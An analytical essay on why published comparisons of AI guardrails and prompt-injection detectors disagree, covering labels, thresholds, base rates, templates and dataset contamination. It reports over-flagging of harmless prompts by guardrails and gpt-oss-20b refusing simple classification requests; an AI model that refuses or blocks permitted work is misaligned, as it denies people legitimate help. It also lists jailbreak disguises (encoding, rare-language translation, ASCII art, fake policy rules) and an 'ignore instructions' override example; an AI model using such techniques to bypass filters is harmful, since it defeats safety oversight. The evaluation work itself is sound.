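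It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, because Li and colleagues don't say which filters caught the 743 prompts that Amazon's service detected. If the content filters caught most of them, the attack filter might have had a low detection rate in both tests. Or the attack filter might have done well on one set of attacks and badly on the other. Amazon's service reports which filters a prompt triggered, so Li and colleagues could probably work out the breakdown from the responses they already have.

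The choice of attacks probably matters too. GuardionAI doesn't specify whether the guardrails received each Crescendo conversation whole or one message at a time, and a filter that sees only an early message has no attack to detect. TAP rewrites a prompt until it works on a particular model. Waibl and colleagues left such attacks out of their test because they think a guardrail's score on them partly reflects which model the attacker was targeting. In GuardionAI's test, Google's product caught only 10.7% of attacks and Microsoft's 27.9%, which suggests that something about the test or its settings lowered the scores of all the cloud companies' filters. That seems more likely than all three products missing most attacks in general, since Amazon's caught 74.1% in NeuralTrust's jailbreak test.

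GuardionAI's choice of F1 as its headline measure also makes its rivals look worse. Its published rates imply that 55% to 59% of the test items were attacks. On such a set, a filter that flagged every item would have an F1 of about 0.73, compared with 0.43 for Microsoft's filter and 0.11 for Amazon's. GuardionAI's own product scored 0.86, but it also flagged 16.3% of the harmless items, while Amazon's filter flagged 0.3%. A buyer who can't tolerate false alarms might reasonably reject both GuardionAI's product and the filter that flags everything, despite their higher F1 scores.

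### Whether a harmless jailbreak is an attack

Lakera defines a prompt injection by what it does to the model's instructions. One example in its documentation tells a translation program to ignore its instructions and output "LOL", which counts as an attack even though the answer would hurt nobody. Another example tells the program to follow instructions precisely and translate a French sentence, and Lakera labels it as harmless.

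Waibl and colleagues, by contrast, classify a jailbreak prompt as harmful or harmless based on the request inside the wrapper. Under that rule, Lakera Guard wrongly flags 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

Waibl and colleagues regard those flags as errors, arguing that specialised guardrails react to the form of an attack instead of the intent behind it. Refusing to answer an innocent question because it is asked in an odd way makes nobody safer. A company that runs a public chatbot might also lose many legitimate users this way, since people paste in role-play prompts they found online without planning any harm.

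In Lakera's defense, it built the product to detect attempts to override a model's instructions. Microsoft's example of a jailbreak, the chatbot named "Yendys", also contains no harmful request. An attacker may well test a wrapper on an innocent question first, and an operator who wants to catch attackers at that stage needs that prompt to be flagged. The argument is stronger for an AI agent with access to email or files, where overriding the instructions can do damage even if no sentence in the prompt sounds dangerous.

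The choice of labeling rule can reverse the ranking. Under the rule that Waibl and colleagues use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 looks much more usable than Lakera Guard, catching 90.5% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. If a tester instead labeled every prompt in the four jailbreak data sets as an attack, the published rates imply that Lakera would detect about 94% and GPT-5.2 about 84%. The test would then contain no harmless prompts, so it could not measure Lakera's false positives.

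But that relabeling would favor Lakera too much, because some of the wrappers aren't attacks. The table shows how often each system flagged the prompts that Waibl and colleagues themselves disguised. Small differences mean little because each row has only about 100 harmless prompts.

| Disguise | Lakera, harmful | Lakera, harmless | GPT-5.2, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request inside code-like structures, such as fake policy rules | 100% | 100% | 48% |
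| Role-play, false authority and similar scenarios | 99% | 94% | 19% |
| Sensitive words split or altered | 94% | 68% | 0% |
| Encoding, such as Base64 | 75% | 58% | 0% |
| Question in the middle of ordinary questions and answers | 92% | 49% | 1% |
| Text drawn as ASCII art | 43% | 44% | 0% |
| Question at the end of ordinary questions and answers | 93% | 41% | 1% |
| Translation into a less common language, such as Zulu | 83% | 20% | 1% |
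| Nonsense string added at the end | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Lakera's argument is strongest for the first two rows. Prompts in the first row may contain a fake rule telling the model to ignore its alignment training, which an attack detector could reasonably flag. Even GPT-5.2, which was instructed only to judge whether each prompt was harmful, flagged almost half of the harmless prompts.

But Lakera Guard also flagged 20% of innocent questions in Zulu and between 41% and 49% of innocent questions placed in a list of other innocent questions. Neither kind of prompt is an attack under anyone's definition. In the content-moderation test, it flagged 20.3% of the undisguised harmless prompts. So the product over-flags by Lakera's own standard too, though at rates well below 81.9%.

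That headline figure is also somewhat fragile. It averages three data sets, on which Lakera's false-positive rates were 53.6%, 95.9% and 96.2%. All 836 harmless prompts in the second data set are versions of a single sentence.

The definitions put generalist models at a disadvantage in the prompt-injection test. Waibl and colleagues asked these models whether a text was harmful, not whether it tried to override instructions. On one public set of injections, GPT-5.2 caught 36.5% and Lakera Guard caught 91.6%. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt written for detecting injections might narrow the gap.

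### The Protect AI detector

A mismatch of tasks can also look like evidence of cheating, or at least of memorization. The security company Protect AI publishes a small prompt-injection detector, here called ProtectAI v2, that anyone can download. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a new detector. ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the paper, but an F1 of 0.000 on 200 items from the public data set JBB-Behaviors.

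Neves and colleagues concluded that ProtectAI v2 had memorized public attacks. They said the 50 prompts overlapped with public data used to train the detector, while JBB-Behaviors contained attacks published after the detector's release, which it failed to detect.

JBB-Behaviors, however, is a list of behaviors, not a collection of attacks. It is part of *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark for testing how well language models resist jailbreaks, which keeps its adversarial prompts in a separate repository of "jailbreak artifacts". JBB-Behaviors lists 100 kinds of misuse that an attacker might want help with, some taken from earlier work. JailbreakBench's documentation also describes 100 benign behaviors, which would account for the 200 items. The harmful half consists of plain requests with no jailbreak around them.

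ProtectAI v2 wasn't built to catch harmful requests. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, it detects prompt injections in English and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain harmful request is even further from its task than a jailbreak, because it contains no attempt to override anything. In the test by Neves and colleagues, the detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the benign ones. Judged as a prompt injection detector, it was right about nearly all of them.

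The score of 0.000 also can't be the best F1 that ProtectAI v2 reached at any threshold, although Neves and colleagues present it that way. With 100 harmful and 100 benign items, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The 0.000 presumably reflects a fixed threshold or an incomplete search. Their own detector's best F1 on the same data was 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything. The gap in AUC is smaller, with 0.747 for their detector and 0.600 for ProtectAI v2.

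Other results suggest that ProtectAI v2 can recognize at least some unfamiliar injections. Protect AI reports 95.3% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from data sets it hadn't used in training. The detector also scored 91.6% on Lakera's private PINT data, although part of PINT comes from public collections that Protect AI might have trained on. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, LLM Guard, the Protect AI toolkit that can run this detector, caught 85.4% of injections in one public set but only 40.3% in another, with false-positive rates below 1%.

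None of this rules out memorization. The perfect score on the 50 prompts means the detector flagged all the jailbreaks among them, despite the disclaimer in its model card, so it probably does recognize familiar phrases. A better test would compare its performance on prompt injections written after its release with its performance on older ones of similar difficulty. The drop from 1.000 to 0.000 could reflect either memorization or a change of task, and it is neither a reproduction nor a replication of Protect AI's results.

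### Whose policy decides what is harmful

In content moderation, testers can disagree about the labels even when they agree about the task, because what counts as harmful depends on a policy. For example, Microsoft designed its text-analysis filter around four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Waibl and colleagues tested it on 11 categories, with 100 prompts in each, and reported a detection rate of 52.9%.

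| Category | Detection rate of Microsoft's filter |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 93% |
| Hate speech | 90% |
| Self-harm | 90% |
| Harm to minors | 88% |
| Physical harm | 74% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 51% |
| Other illegal activities | 29% |
| Harmful manipulation, such as scams | 26% |
| Dishonesty, such as plagiarism and spam | 21% |
| Privacy violations | 13% |
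| Cyberattacks | 7% |

The filter caught an average of 87% on the four categories closest to Microsoft's own and 25% on the six at the bottom of the table. A tester would therefore rate the product good under Microsoft's policy and mediocre under the broader one. The broader test is still useful to buyers, since a company that needs protection against requests for malware should know that this filter provides almost none, but it doesn't show that the filter performs badly on the categories Microsoft meant it to cover.

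Some of the individual labels are also debatable. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline prompts, yet their harmful examples include a question about how to avoid being recognized at a group sex event and another about stealing a colleague's ideas. Many services would refuse the second, but the first concerns something legal for adults in many countries, and a sexual-health service might want to answer it. On average, the 24 systems in this test caught 90.6% of the prompts about harm to minors and 65.7% of those about dishonesty. Some of that difference may come from developers deciding that helping with a plagiarized essay isn't a safety problem.

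One remedy is to take the policy from the organizations that will have to apply it. *GuardSet-X* (2025), also known as Poly-Guard, is a data set built from the safety guidelines of eight domains, including finance, law and code generation. It is a different project from the PolyGuard guardrails that Waibl and colleagues tested. *GuardSet-X* evaluated 19 guardrail models on this data and found that many had F1 scores that varied widely between risk categories. It attributes this to limited coverage of specialist domains.

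That reading is plausible, but a low score here can have two causes. A guardrail may fail to recognize a request for insider trading tips, or it may recognize the request but allow it because its own policy has no rule against it. Domain-specific labels are more relevant to a bank than a general list of harms, but they also make the comparison depend on which products were trained on, or given, rules like the bank's.

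The people who compiled the eight public collections had labeled all 1,018 sampled entries as malicious or harmful. Li and colleagues overruled 166 of those labels (16%) because they judged that the entries posed no actual threat in real business settings, and they kept those entries in the test as harmless examples.

Since they report how many prompts each product flagged in both groups, one can work out the detection rates under the original labels.

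| Product | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| Lakera Guard | 81.8% | 95.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 74.7% | 87.2% |
| Azure Content Safety | 72.6% | 83.9% |

The new labels raised every product's detection rate by 11 to 14 points but did not change the ranking. DKnownAI Guard's lead over Lakera grew from five prompts to ten, and both margins are small.

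Results from rival products mostly support these label changes, although a vendor that relabels its own test data invites suspicion. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Lakera's products each passed between 85% and 90% of the 166 relabeled entries, but only 5% to 16% of the other 852. If Li and colleagues had just been excusing their own product's misses, the rival products would probably have flagged many more of the entries it let through.

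The relabeled entries are a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use, though. Li and colleagues describe them as ambiguous boundary cases that share features with harmful prompts, and expect a higher false-positive rate on them than on ordinary text. Yet Lakera Guard flagged 12.7% of these entries, compared with 20.3% of the everyday requests that Waibl and colleagues chose because they were clearly harmless. The rate on the relabeled entries may be lower because Li and colleagues counted only Lakera's high-confidence detections.

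## Unequal settings and weak baselines

Even with the same prompts and labels, a tester can determine which guardrail wins a comparison by choosing the settings or the baselines. The threshold is often the setting that affects the result most.

### One detector, two thresholds

Suppose a detector gives every text a risk score. The scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful texts have the same spread but a mean of 2.

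To wrongly flag only 1% of harmless texts, the detector needs a threshold of 2.33. That is 0.33 above the mean score for harmful texts, so the detector catches 1 − Φ(0.33), or 37%, of them. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, the threshold falls to 1.28, which is 0.72 below the harmful mean, and the detector catches Φ(0.72), or 76%, of harmful texts.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | F1 if half the texts are harmful |
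|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 64% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 76% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.84 |

A tester who ran this detector under two brand names, at false-positive rates of 1% and 10%, would report that one product beat the other by 39 points. Unequal thresholds can also make the worse product win. A better detector, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart, catches 57% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is nearly 20 points less than the weaker detector catches at 10%.

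The same arithmetic applies to real results. In the jailbreak test by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 15.9%, and the newer GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% with a rate of 12.5%. Under the normal model, these rates correspond to separations of 2.31 and 2.25 standard deviations. Waibl and colleagues count this pair among those in which the newer or larger model raises fewer false alarms, but the two models could just as well be roughly equal detectors, with GPT-5.4 more reluctant to flag prompts. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over several data sets.

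### Thresholds chosen after seeing the answers

A vendor can also pick the threshold that gives its own product the best score on the test. For the imaginary detector, the best F1 on a test set that is half harmful is 0.84, at a false-positive rate of about 20%. If the vendor reports that score but runs an identical rival at a fixed 1% false-positive rate, the rival scores 0.54.

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, complain that published tests of attack detectors often tune the threshold separately for each data set and don't disclose the operating point. They work for Constellation Network, the company behind the Gate detector. Their own main results use a single threshold for all 16 public data sets, which hold 12,111 prompts in total. Using predictions on held-out data, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept the false-positive rate at or below 1%.

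They also publish comparisons in which they reset Gate's threshold on a data set to match a rival's published false-positive rate. These show how much tuning to one data set can raise a score. On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts, the single threshold gave Gate an F1 of 80.2%, 7.8 points behind the best published rival. A threshold chosen for those prompts raised it to 91.9%, 3.9 points ahead.

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they picked these thresholds on the same prompts they then scored, and say this slightly overstates the results. The overstatement due to chance is probably slight, since a single number can't be fitted very closely to hundreds of prompts. But the scores benefit more from having a separate threshold for each data set, which a customer with one threshold for all traffic wouldn't have.

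The choice of which rematches to print also favors Gate. For rivals other than Lakera Guard, Goehausen and Sousa print a rematch only if the new threshold improves Gate's score, and they go down the list of rivals until one qualifies. On the deepset collection of prompt injections, Gate leads its best rival by 2.8 points in the main comparison, but the printed rematch is against Vigil, a much weaker tool, which Gate beats by 30.2 points. Readers can spot this only because Goehausen and Sousa explain their rules, which many vendors don't.

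Goehausen and Sousa's complaint about undisclosed operating points is well founded. In the competitors' results they collected, testers published the false-positive rate less often than any other measure. Lakera Guard's published scores on three data sets didn't include that rate, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate to a 1% false-positive rate and compared it with Lakera Guard at an unknown operating point. One of those comparisons gives Gate another lead of 30.2 points.

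Guardrails with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. Goehausen and Sousa cite an earlier test by Palit and colleagues, in which Lakera Guard had an F1 of 82.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.7% on the deepset dataset. If that test used all 662 prompts, Lakera Guard caught about 71% of the injections. When Waibl and colleagues ran it on the 662 prompts, it caught 91.6% of the injections and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the harmless prompts, which works out to an F1 of 85%. The F1 scores differ by less than three points, but the false-positive rate in the second test is more than 20 times as high. Lakera may have updated the product between the tests, or the testers may have used different settings.

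### Rare attacks

A guardrail that does well on a test set can produce mostly false alarms in real traffic, where attacks may be much rarer. For example, a guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms on a million prompts if nearly all of them were benign.

| | Half are attacks | One in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 475,000 | 950 |
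| Harmless prompts flagged | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The guardrail is equally good in both columns, but in the second, more than ten of every eleven alarms are false. The operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to raise precision to 50%.

Few tests can measure a rate that low. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which led in content moderation in Waibl and colleagues' test, flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, a result they note is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the model's precision could be from 7% to nearly 100%.

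The base rate of attacks can also reverse a ranking. Goehausen and Sousa report two settings for Gate. The stricter one catches 95.4% of attacks with 1.0% false positives, and the looser one catches 98.9% with 4.2%. The looser setting has the higher F1 on their data, 98.7% against 97.4%. However, a chance baseline in their paper implies that about 73% of their prompts were attacks or harmful requests, so there were few benign prompts to produce false positives. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, the stricter setting would have an F1 of 16% and the looser one 4.5%.

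Accuracy has the same weakness. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ranked ten downloadable guardrails by accuracy on 1,445 prompts, of which 935 were harmful. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 64.7% and beaten seven of the ten. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 48.4%. It correctly let through 97.3% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. A company with few attackers and many customers who have little patience for wrongly blocked prompts might still prefer it to the filter that flags everything.

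### From a product's output to a verdict

Guardrails return their judgments in different forms, such as a severity score, a confidence level, a category or a sentence. The tester has to convert each of these to "flagged" or "passed", and the conversion rule works as another threshold.

In the test that DKnownAI Guard won, Li and colleagues counted any severity above zero from Microsoft's content filter as a block. For Lakera Guard, they counted only its two highest confidence levels. Microsoft's content filter therefore ran at its most sensitive setting, while Lakera Guard could have flagged more with a lower threshold.

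Microsoft's service had the lowest detection rate, and no other severity cutoff could have raised it. A higher cutoff might have reduced its false-positive rate, which was the highest of the four. Lakera Guard missed 40 of the 852 harmful prompts, ten more than DKnownAI Guard. If Lakera's lower confidence levels would have caught 11 of those 40, using them would have given it the highest detection rate, though probably with more false positives. Li and colleagues could settle this by rescoring Lakera's responses, if they kept them.

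The two scales also measure different things. A severity level rates how bad the content is, while a confidence level estimates how likely the filter's classification is to be correct. A mildly offensive text can have a low severity level and a high confidence level, so there is no obvious way to convert a cutoff on one scale to a cutoff on the other.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which tests guardrails in Southeast Asian languages, avoids an arbitrary cutoff by using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. For self-hosted models, it uses the probability that the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". For commercial services that return ordered levels, it converts the levels to numbers, but a product with four levels still has only a few real points on its curve.

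A product that scores well across all thresholds is still of little use to a customer if it runs at a bad one. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored 83.1 out of 100 on general English prompts in this test, where random guessing would score about 50. On the content-moderation prompts used by Waibl and colleagues, it caught 18.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The data differ, but the results are consistent with a model that ranks texts fairly well but flags far too few of them.

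Temperature settings may also affect detection rates. Waibl and colleagues found that ShieldGemma-2B's detection rate was 6.5 points higher in an earlier run, and they attribute the drop to setting the temperature to zero. At zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. At a higher temperature, a model that assigns "harmful" a 30% probability will sometimes answer "harmful", so it catches some prompts it would miss at zero.

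Results for the other models in that comparison show how much the conversion rule matters. Waibl and colleagues rewrote some of the code that reads the models' replies. ThinkGuard's detection rate on prompt moderation then rose by 9.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.9, although nobody had retrained either model. The researchers attribute these gains mostly to the new code and test settings.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B ranks first in content moderation because it was scored in strict mode, which counts the verdict "Controversial" as harmful. In loose mode, its detection rate would fall from 94.9% to 82.3%. If Waibl and colleagues had scored both sizes of Qwen3Guard in loose mode, the 8B model would have ranked 16th of 24. Strict mode also had no downside here, because the test has no borderline prompts, which the "Controversial" verdict is presumably meant for. On ordinary traffic, the choice between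 the modes could be much harder.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no readable answer to 19.7% of the content-moderation prompts, often because it refused instead of returning the requested 0 or 1. Waibl and colleagues excluded these replies, but a developer might reasonably treat a refusal as a sign that the prompt is harmful and block it. That rule would shrink the larger gpt-oss-120b's lead in jailbreak detection from 18.5 points to 11.1.

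Waibl and colleagues treated Anthropic's models differently because a separate safety classifier sometimes stops the model before it answers. They counted these stops as blocks, since Anthropic's documentation describes them as the classifier's output. This gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false-positive rate of 14.4% on jailbreaks. The rate would have been 3.5% if they had excluded the stops, as they did written refusals. Counting the stops seems right for a company that wants to know which customers will get an error message, but it is less informative about how well the model itself classifies prompts.

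### Prompt templates

Many guardrails are language models that expect a prompt in a particular format. Young tested five of them with six templates written for particular guardrails and one short generic template. The table gives their accuracy on all 1,445 prompts.

| Guardrail | Own template | Generic template | Best of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 1.0 points |
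| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 1.2 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2% | 59.3% | 62.4% | 3.3 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4% | 58.2% | 61.1% | 6.8 points |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2% | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 points |

None of the five guardrails did best with its own template. For the first two, the differences were within the noise and their order never changed, but the order of the other three depended on the template. ShieldGemma-2B came last with the generic template and third with the one written for Meta's Prompt Guard. A vendor that wanted a rival to look weak could choose the generic template and accurately say that it used the same prompt for every model.

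Young concludes that ShieldGemma-2B relies on the structure of the prompt more than on an understanding of harm. Another explanation is that some templates make it flag more prompts. Almost two thirds of the prompts were harmful, so such a template would raise the model's accuracy even if the model got no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Detection and false-positive rates for each template would show which explanation is correct.

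Part of the variation also comes from parsing the models' answers. Young's code couldn't interpret 13% to 21% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's replies, so some of the model's apparent errors may be failures to follow an unfamiliar format.

### The missing baseline

Li and colleagues compared four commercial guardrails with each other but not with a generalist model. This comparison can't show whether any of the products is worth buying, because a company that runs a chatbot already has access to a language model that it can ask whether a prompt is harmful.

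*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an earlier study in the BELLS project, included this baseline. According to Waibl and colleagues' summary, generalist models that were simply asked whether a query was harmful outperformed the commercial guardrails.

BELLS-O, the successor by Waibl and colleagues, found that generalist models and specialised detectors performed equally well on content moderation. Generalist models offered better trade-offs between detection and false alarms on jailbreaks, while two specialised detectors, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, did better on prompt injection.

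Much of the change on content moderation seems to come from which guardrails took part. The specialised systems at the top of BELLS-O are models that anyone can download, such as Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard. The proprietary services still trail a plainly prompted generalist on both measures:

| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, downloadable guardrail | 94.9% | 0.0% |
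| gpt-oss-120b, generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Microsoft's text-analysis filter | 52.9% | 1.7% |

So the earlier finding about commercial products still holds in this part of BELLS-O, at least for the three services tested. Microsoft's filter is also at a disadvantage because its policy is narrower, as the comparison of harm categories showed.

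BELLS-O also differs in having a separate leaderboard for each task. Waibl and colleagues ran specialised systems only on their primary task, except Lakera Guard, which its maker built for more than one. A jailbreak detector therefore isn't penalised for missing a plain harmful request. That is fair to the products, but it leaves Qwen3Guard and other content-moderation guardrails out of the jailbreak results, even though Waibl and colleagues label jailbreaks by the harmfulness of the request inside the wrapper, which is what those guardrails assess. As a result, the generalists beat only five dedicated detectors. Qwen3Guard-8B might have been a serious competitor. In Young's test, it caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts, most of which were jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversation.

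On prompt injection, the generalist models were probably the weak baseline, because Waibl and colleagues asked them about harm rather than overriding instructions. Most of the specialised detectors' lead comes from the deepset collection, where many injections ask for nothing dangerous. PIGuard caught 85.2% of them and gpt-oss-120b caught 44.5%. On the other collection, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% and PIGuard caught 99.0%.

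The data, the guardrails and the generalist models all changed between the two BELLS studies, so comparing their results can't show how much each change contributed. In both studies, a generalist model with a one-line prompt was a strong competitor on content moderation.

Giving every generalist the same prompt doesn't make the comparison equal, because a shared prompt can handicap some models. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. The plain prompt asked for a 1 if the text was harmful and a 0 if it wasn't. The second described a content-moderation system and mentioned general usage policies, and the third added the test's 11 harm categories. The table shows accuracy on the 1,400 content-moderation prompts.

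| Model | Plain | Longer | Longer, with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Waibl and colleagues used the plain prompt for every model because it didn't steer any of them toward the test's categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored ten points lower with it, and they say its results understate what it can do. The choice doesn't appear to favor generalist models as a group, since the plain prompt had the lowest average score of the three prompts, by a small margin. They also turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, to limit cost and delay. A buyer who can wait a few seconds for a verdict might get better results with more reasoning.

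Which model looks cheaper also depends on the setup. When prompts were processed one at a time, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost 13 cents per 1,000 prompts and gpt-oss-120b cost 6 cents. Qwen3Guard's cost fell to 0.4 cents when Waibl and colleagues ran it on large batches with a cheaper graphics processor.

A generalist baseline can also show what specialised training adds. Tasawong and colleagues tested Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B beside Llama-3.1 8B, a generalist of the same size and family. The guardrail averaged 80.2 on prompts, against 78.1 for the generalist, and 77.7 on responses, against 66.0. The training therefore seems to have helped mainly with judging responses, which a comparison with other guardrails would not have shown. Among Google's models, the generalist Gemma-3 4B averaged 79.6 on prompts, slightly above the specialised ShieldGemma 9B at 78.3, though it may have benefited from being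 a newer model.

### Are default settings a fair test?

A vendor that runs a rival at its default settings can reply that customers use it that way, which is probably true for many of them. A small company may install a guardrail, leave the settings alone and never collect the labeled examples it would need to choose a threshold. If ShieldGemma-2B lets through four fifths of harmful prompts at its default settings, that company needs to know, even if a better threshold exists. Independent testers use defaults too. Waibl and colleagues, for example, ran Lakera Guard with its default policy.

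The reply works only if the vendor treats its own product the same way. A new customer does not get a threshold that the vendor's engineers picked for the test. The tested version may also differ from the deployed one. Goehausen and Sousa note that the Gate model their company deploys has had further training on internal data, so its results in use may differ from those in their paper.

Some products don't have a single default to test. Amazon's customers, for example, choose which policies to switch on. Other vendors help customers choose the settings. According to Goehausen and Sousa, Lakera advertises a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, measured on an internal benchmark after the kind of calibration it does for each new customer. In the third-party tests they cite, Lakera Guard flagged 12.4% and 17.4% of prompts in two sets of harmless text. A default test would be unfair to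 Lakera if most of its customers get that calibration, but anyone who signs up without it can't rely on the advertised figure.

Defaults also reflect each company's guess about how many false alarms its customers will tolerate. If one vendor's default gives a false-positive rate of 10% and another's gives 1%, the first product will probably catch more attacks, as the imaginary detector did against itself. The first vendor can fairly advertise that result if it says that both products ran at their defaults and gives both false-positive rates. It can't conclude that its detector is better, because a customer of the second product might close the gap by adjusting the threshold.

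## Test data that favours some products

Even when products are compared with equal settings, one guardrail can win because its developers trained it on prompts like those in the test. In the extreme case, called contamination, the training data included the test items or close copies of them. Often the training and test prompts are less alike and only come from the same collection, text generator or company. Either way, part of the score comes from the similarity, and a customer with different traffic won't get that benefit.

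### Learning the source instead of the intent

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks from an online forum, all written as role-play, and 1,000 harmless office emails, all with a subject line. The developer trains a detector on four fifths of each collection and tests it on the rest. The detector classifies every test item correctly, but it has learned only that text with a subject line is harmless. It will pass an email with malicious instructions planted in it and flag a child's request for the chatbot to play a pirate.

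The held-out test items couldn't reveal this problem because, in both collections, a text's label could be inferred from its source. Testing on emails from a third collection, some of them malicious, would have revealed it.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference such a check makes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 18 public data sets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, along with ordinary questions and emails. Merge two similar password sets, which leaves 17.
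2. Run each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and record its activations: the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer at the end of the prompt.
3. Train a linear classifier on these numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is malicious.
4. Test the classifier by ordinary cross-validation in five parts, with the prompts from all the data sets shuffled together.
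5. Test it again by leaving out one data set at a time. Train on 16 data sets, test on the 17th, and repeat until each has been left out once.
6. For each kind of test, pool the scores of all the held-out prompts and compute the AUC.

The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With activations from three other language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

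Six of the data sets come with official test items, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on each one separately.

| Data set | Rest of the set in training | Whole set left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav, attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap, password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron, office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
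| Deepset, prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard, attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each data set, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that training on part of a collection can raise scores on the rest of it by 15 to 25 points.

The pooled AUC may exaggerate the drop somewhat because it combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and 0.3 from one may indicate as much danger as 0.6 from another. Indeed, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets. But the classifier also ranked prompts poorly within some individual data sets. The AUC was only 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections planted in emails, tables and code.

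### Fixes that failed

To see how easily a detector could use a prompt's source as a shortcut, Fomin trained another classifier to name the data set each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing. It used sparse features, which re-encode the activations so that only a few dozen of 131,072 values are active at once. With the raw activations, which produced the AUC of 0.912, it was right 89.1% of the time.

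That doesn't prove the attack detector uses the source. A person can tell an email from a forum post and still judge both by their content. When Fomin deleted 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular data sets, the AUC fell by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Nor did any of seven standard remedies close it:

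| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out data sets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalize the classifier for telling data sets apart during training | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the data set | −1.75 |
| Weight each data set by the inverse of its size | −1.0 |
| Weight each data set by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
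| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete 22 source-dependent features (tested on Google's Gemma model only) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks planted in the output of an agent's tools. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The information that identifies a data set therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which makes it hard to delete one without the other. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so a more careful search might make them work better.

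Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in how customers judge detectors. The data and code are public, so others can check the main result. Fomin claims in the paper's introduction that the classifier beats Prompt Guard 2, Meta's attack detector, on indirect prompt injection at matched false-positive rates, but a table in the appendix contradicts this. At Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, Fomin's classifier caught 20.5% of these attacks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, the classifier caught 60.4% and Meta's LlamaGuard caught 27.4%, but LlamaGuard is mainly a content-moderation model.

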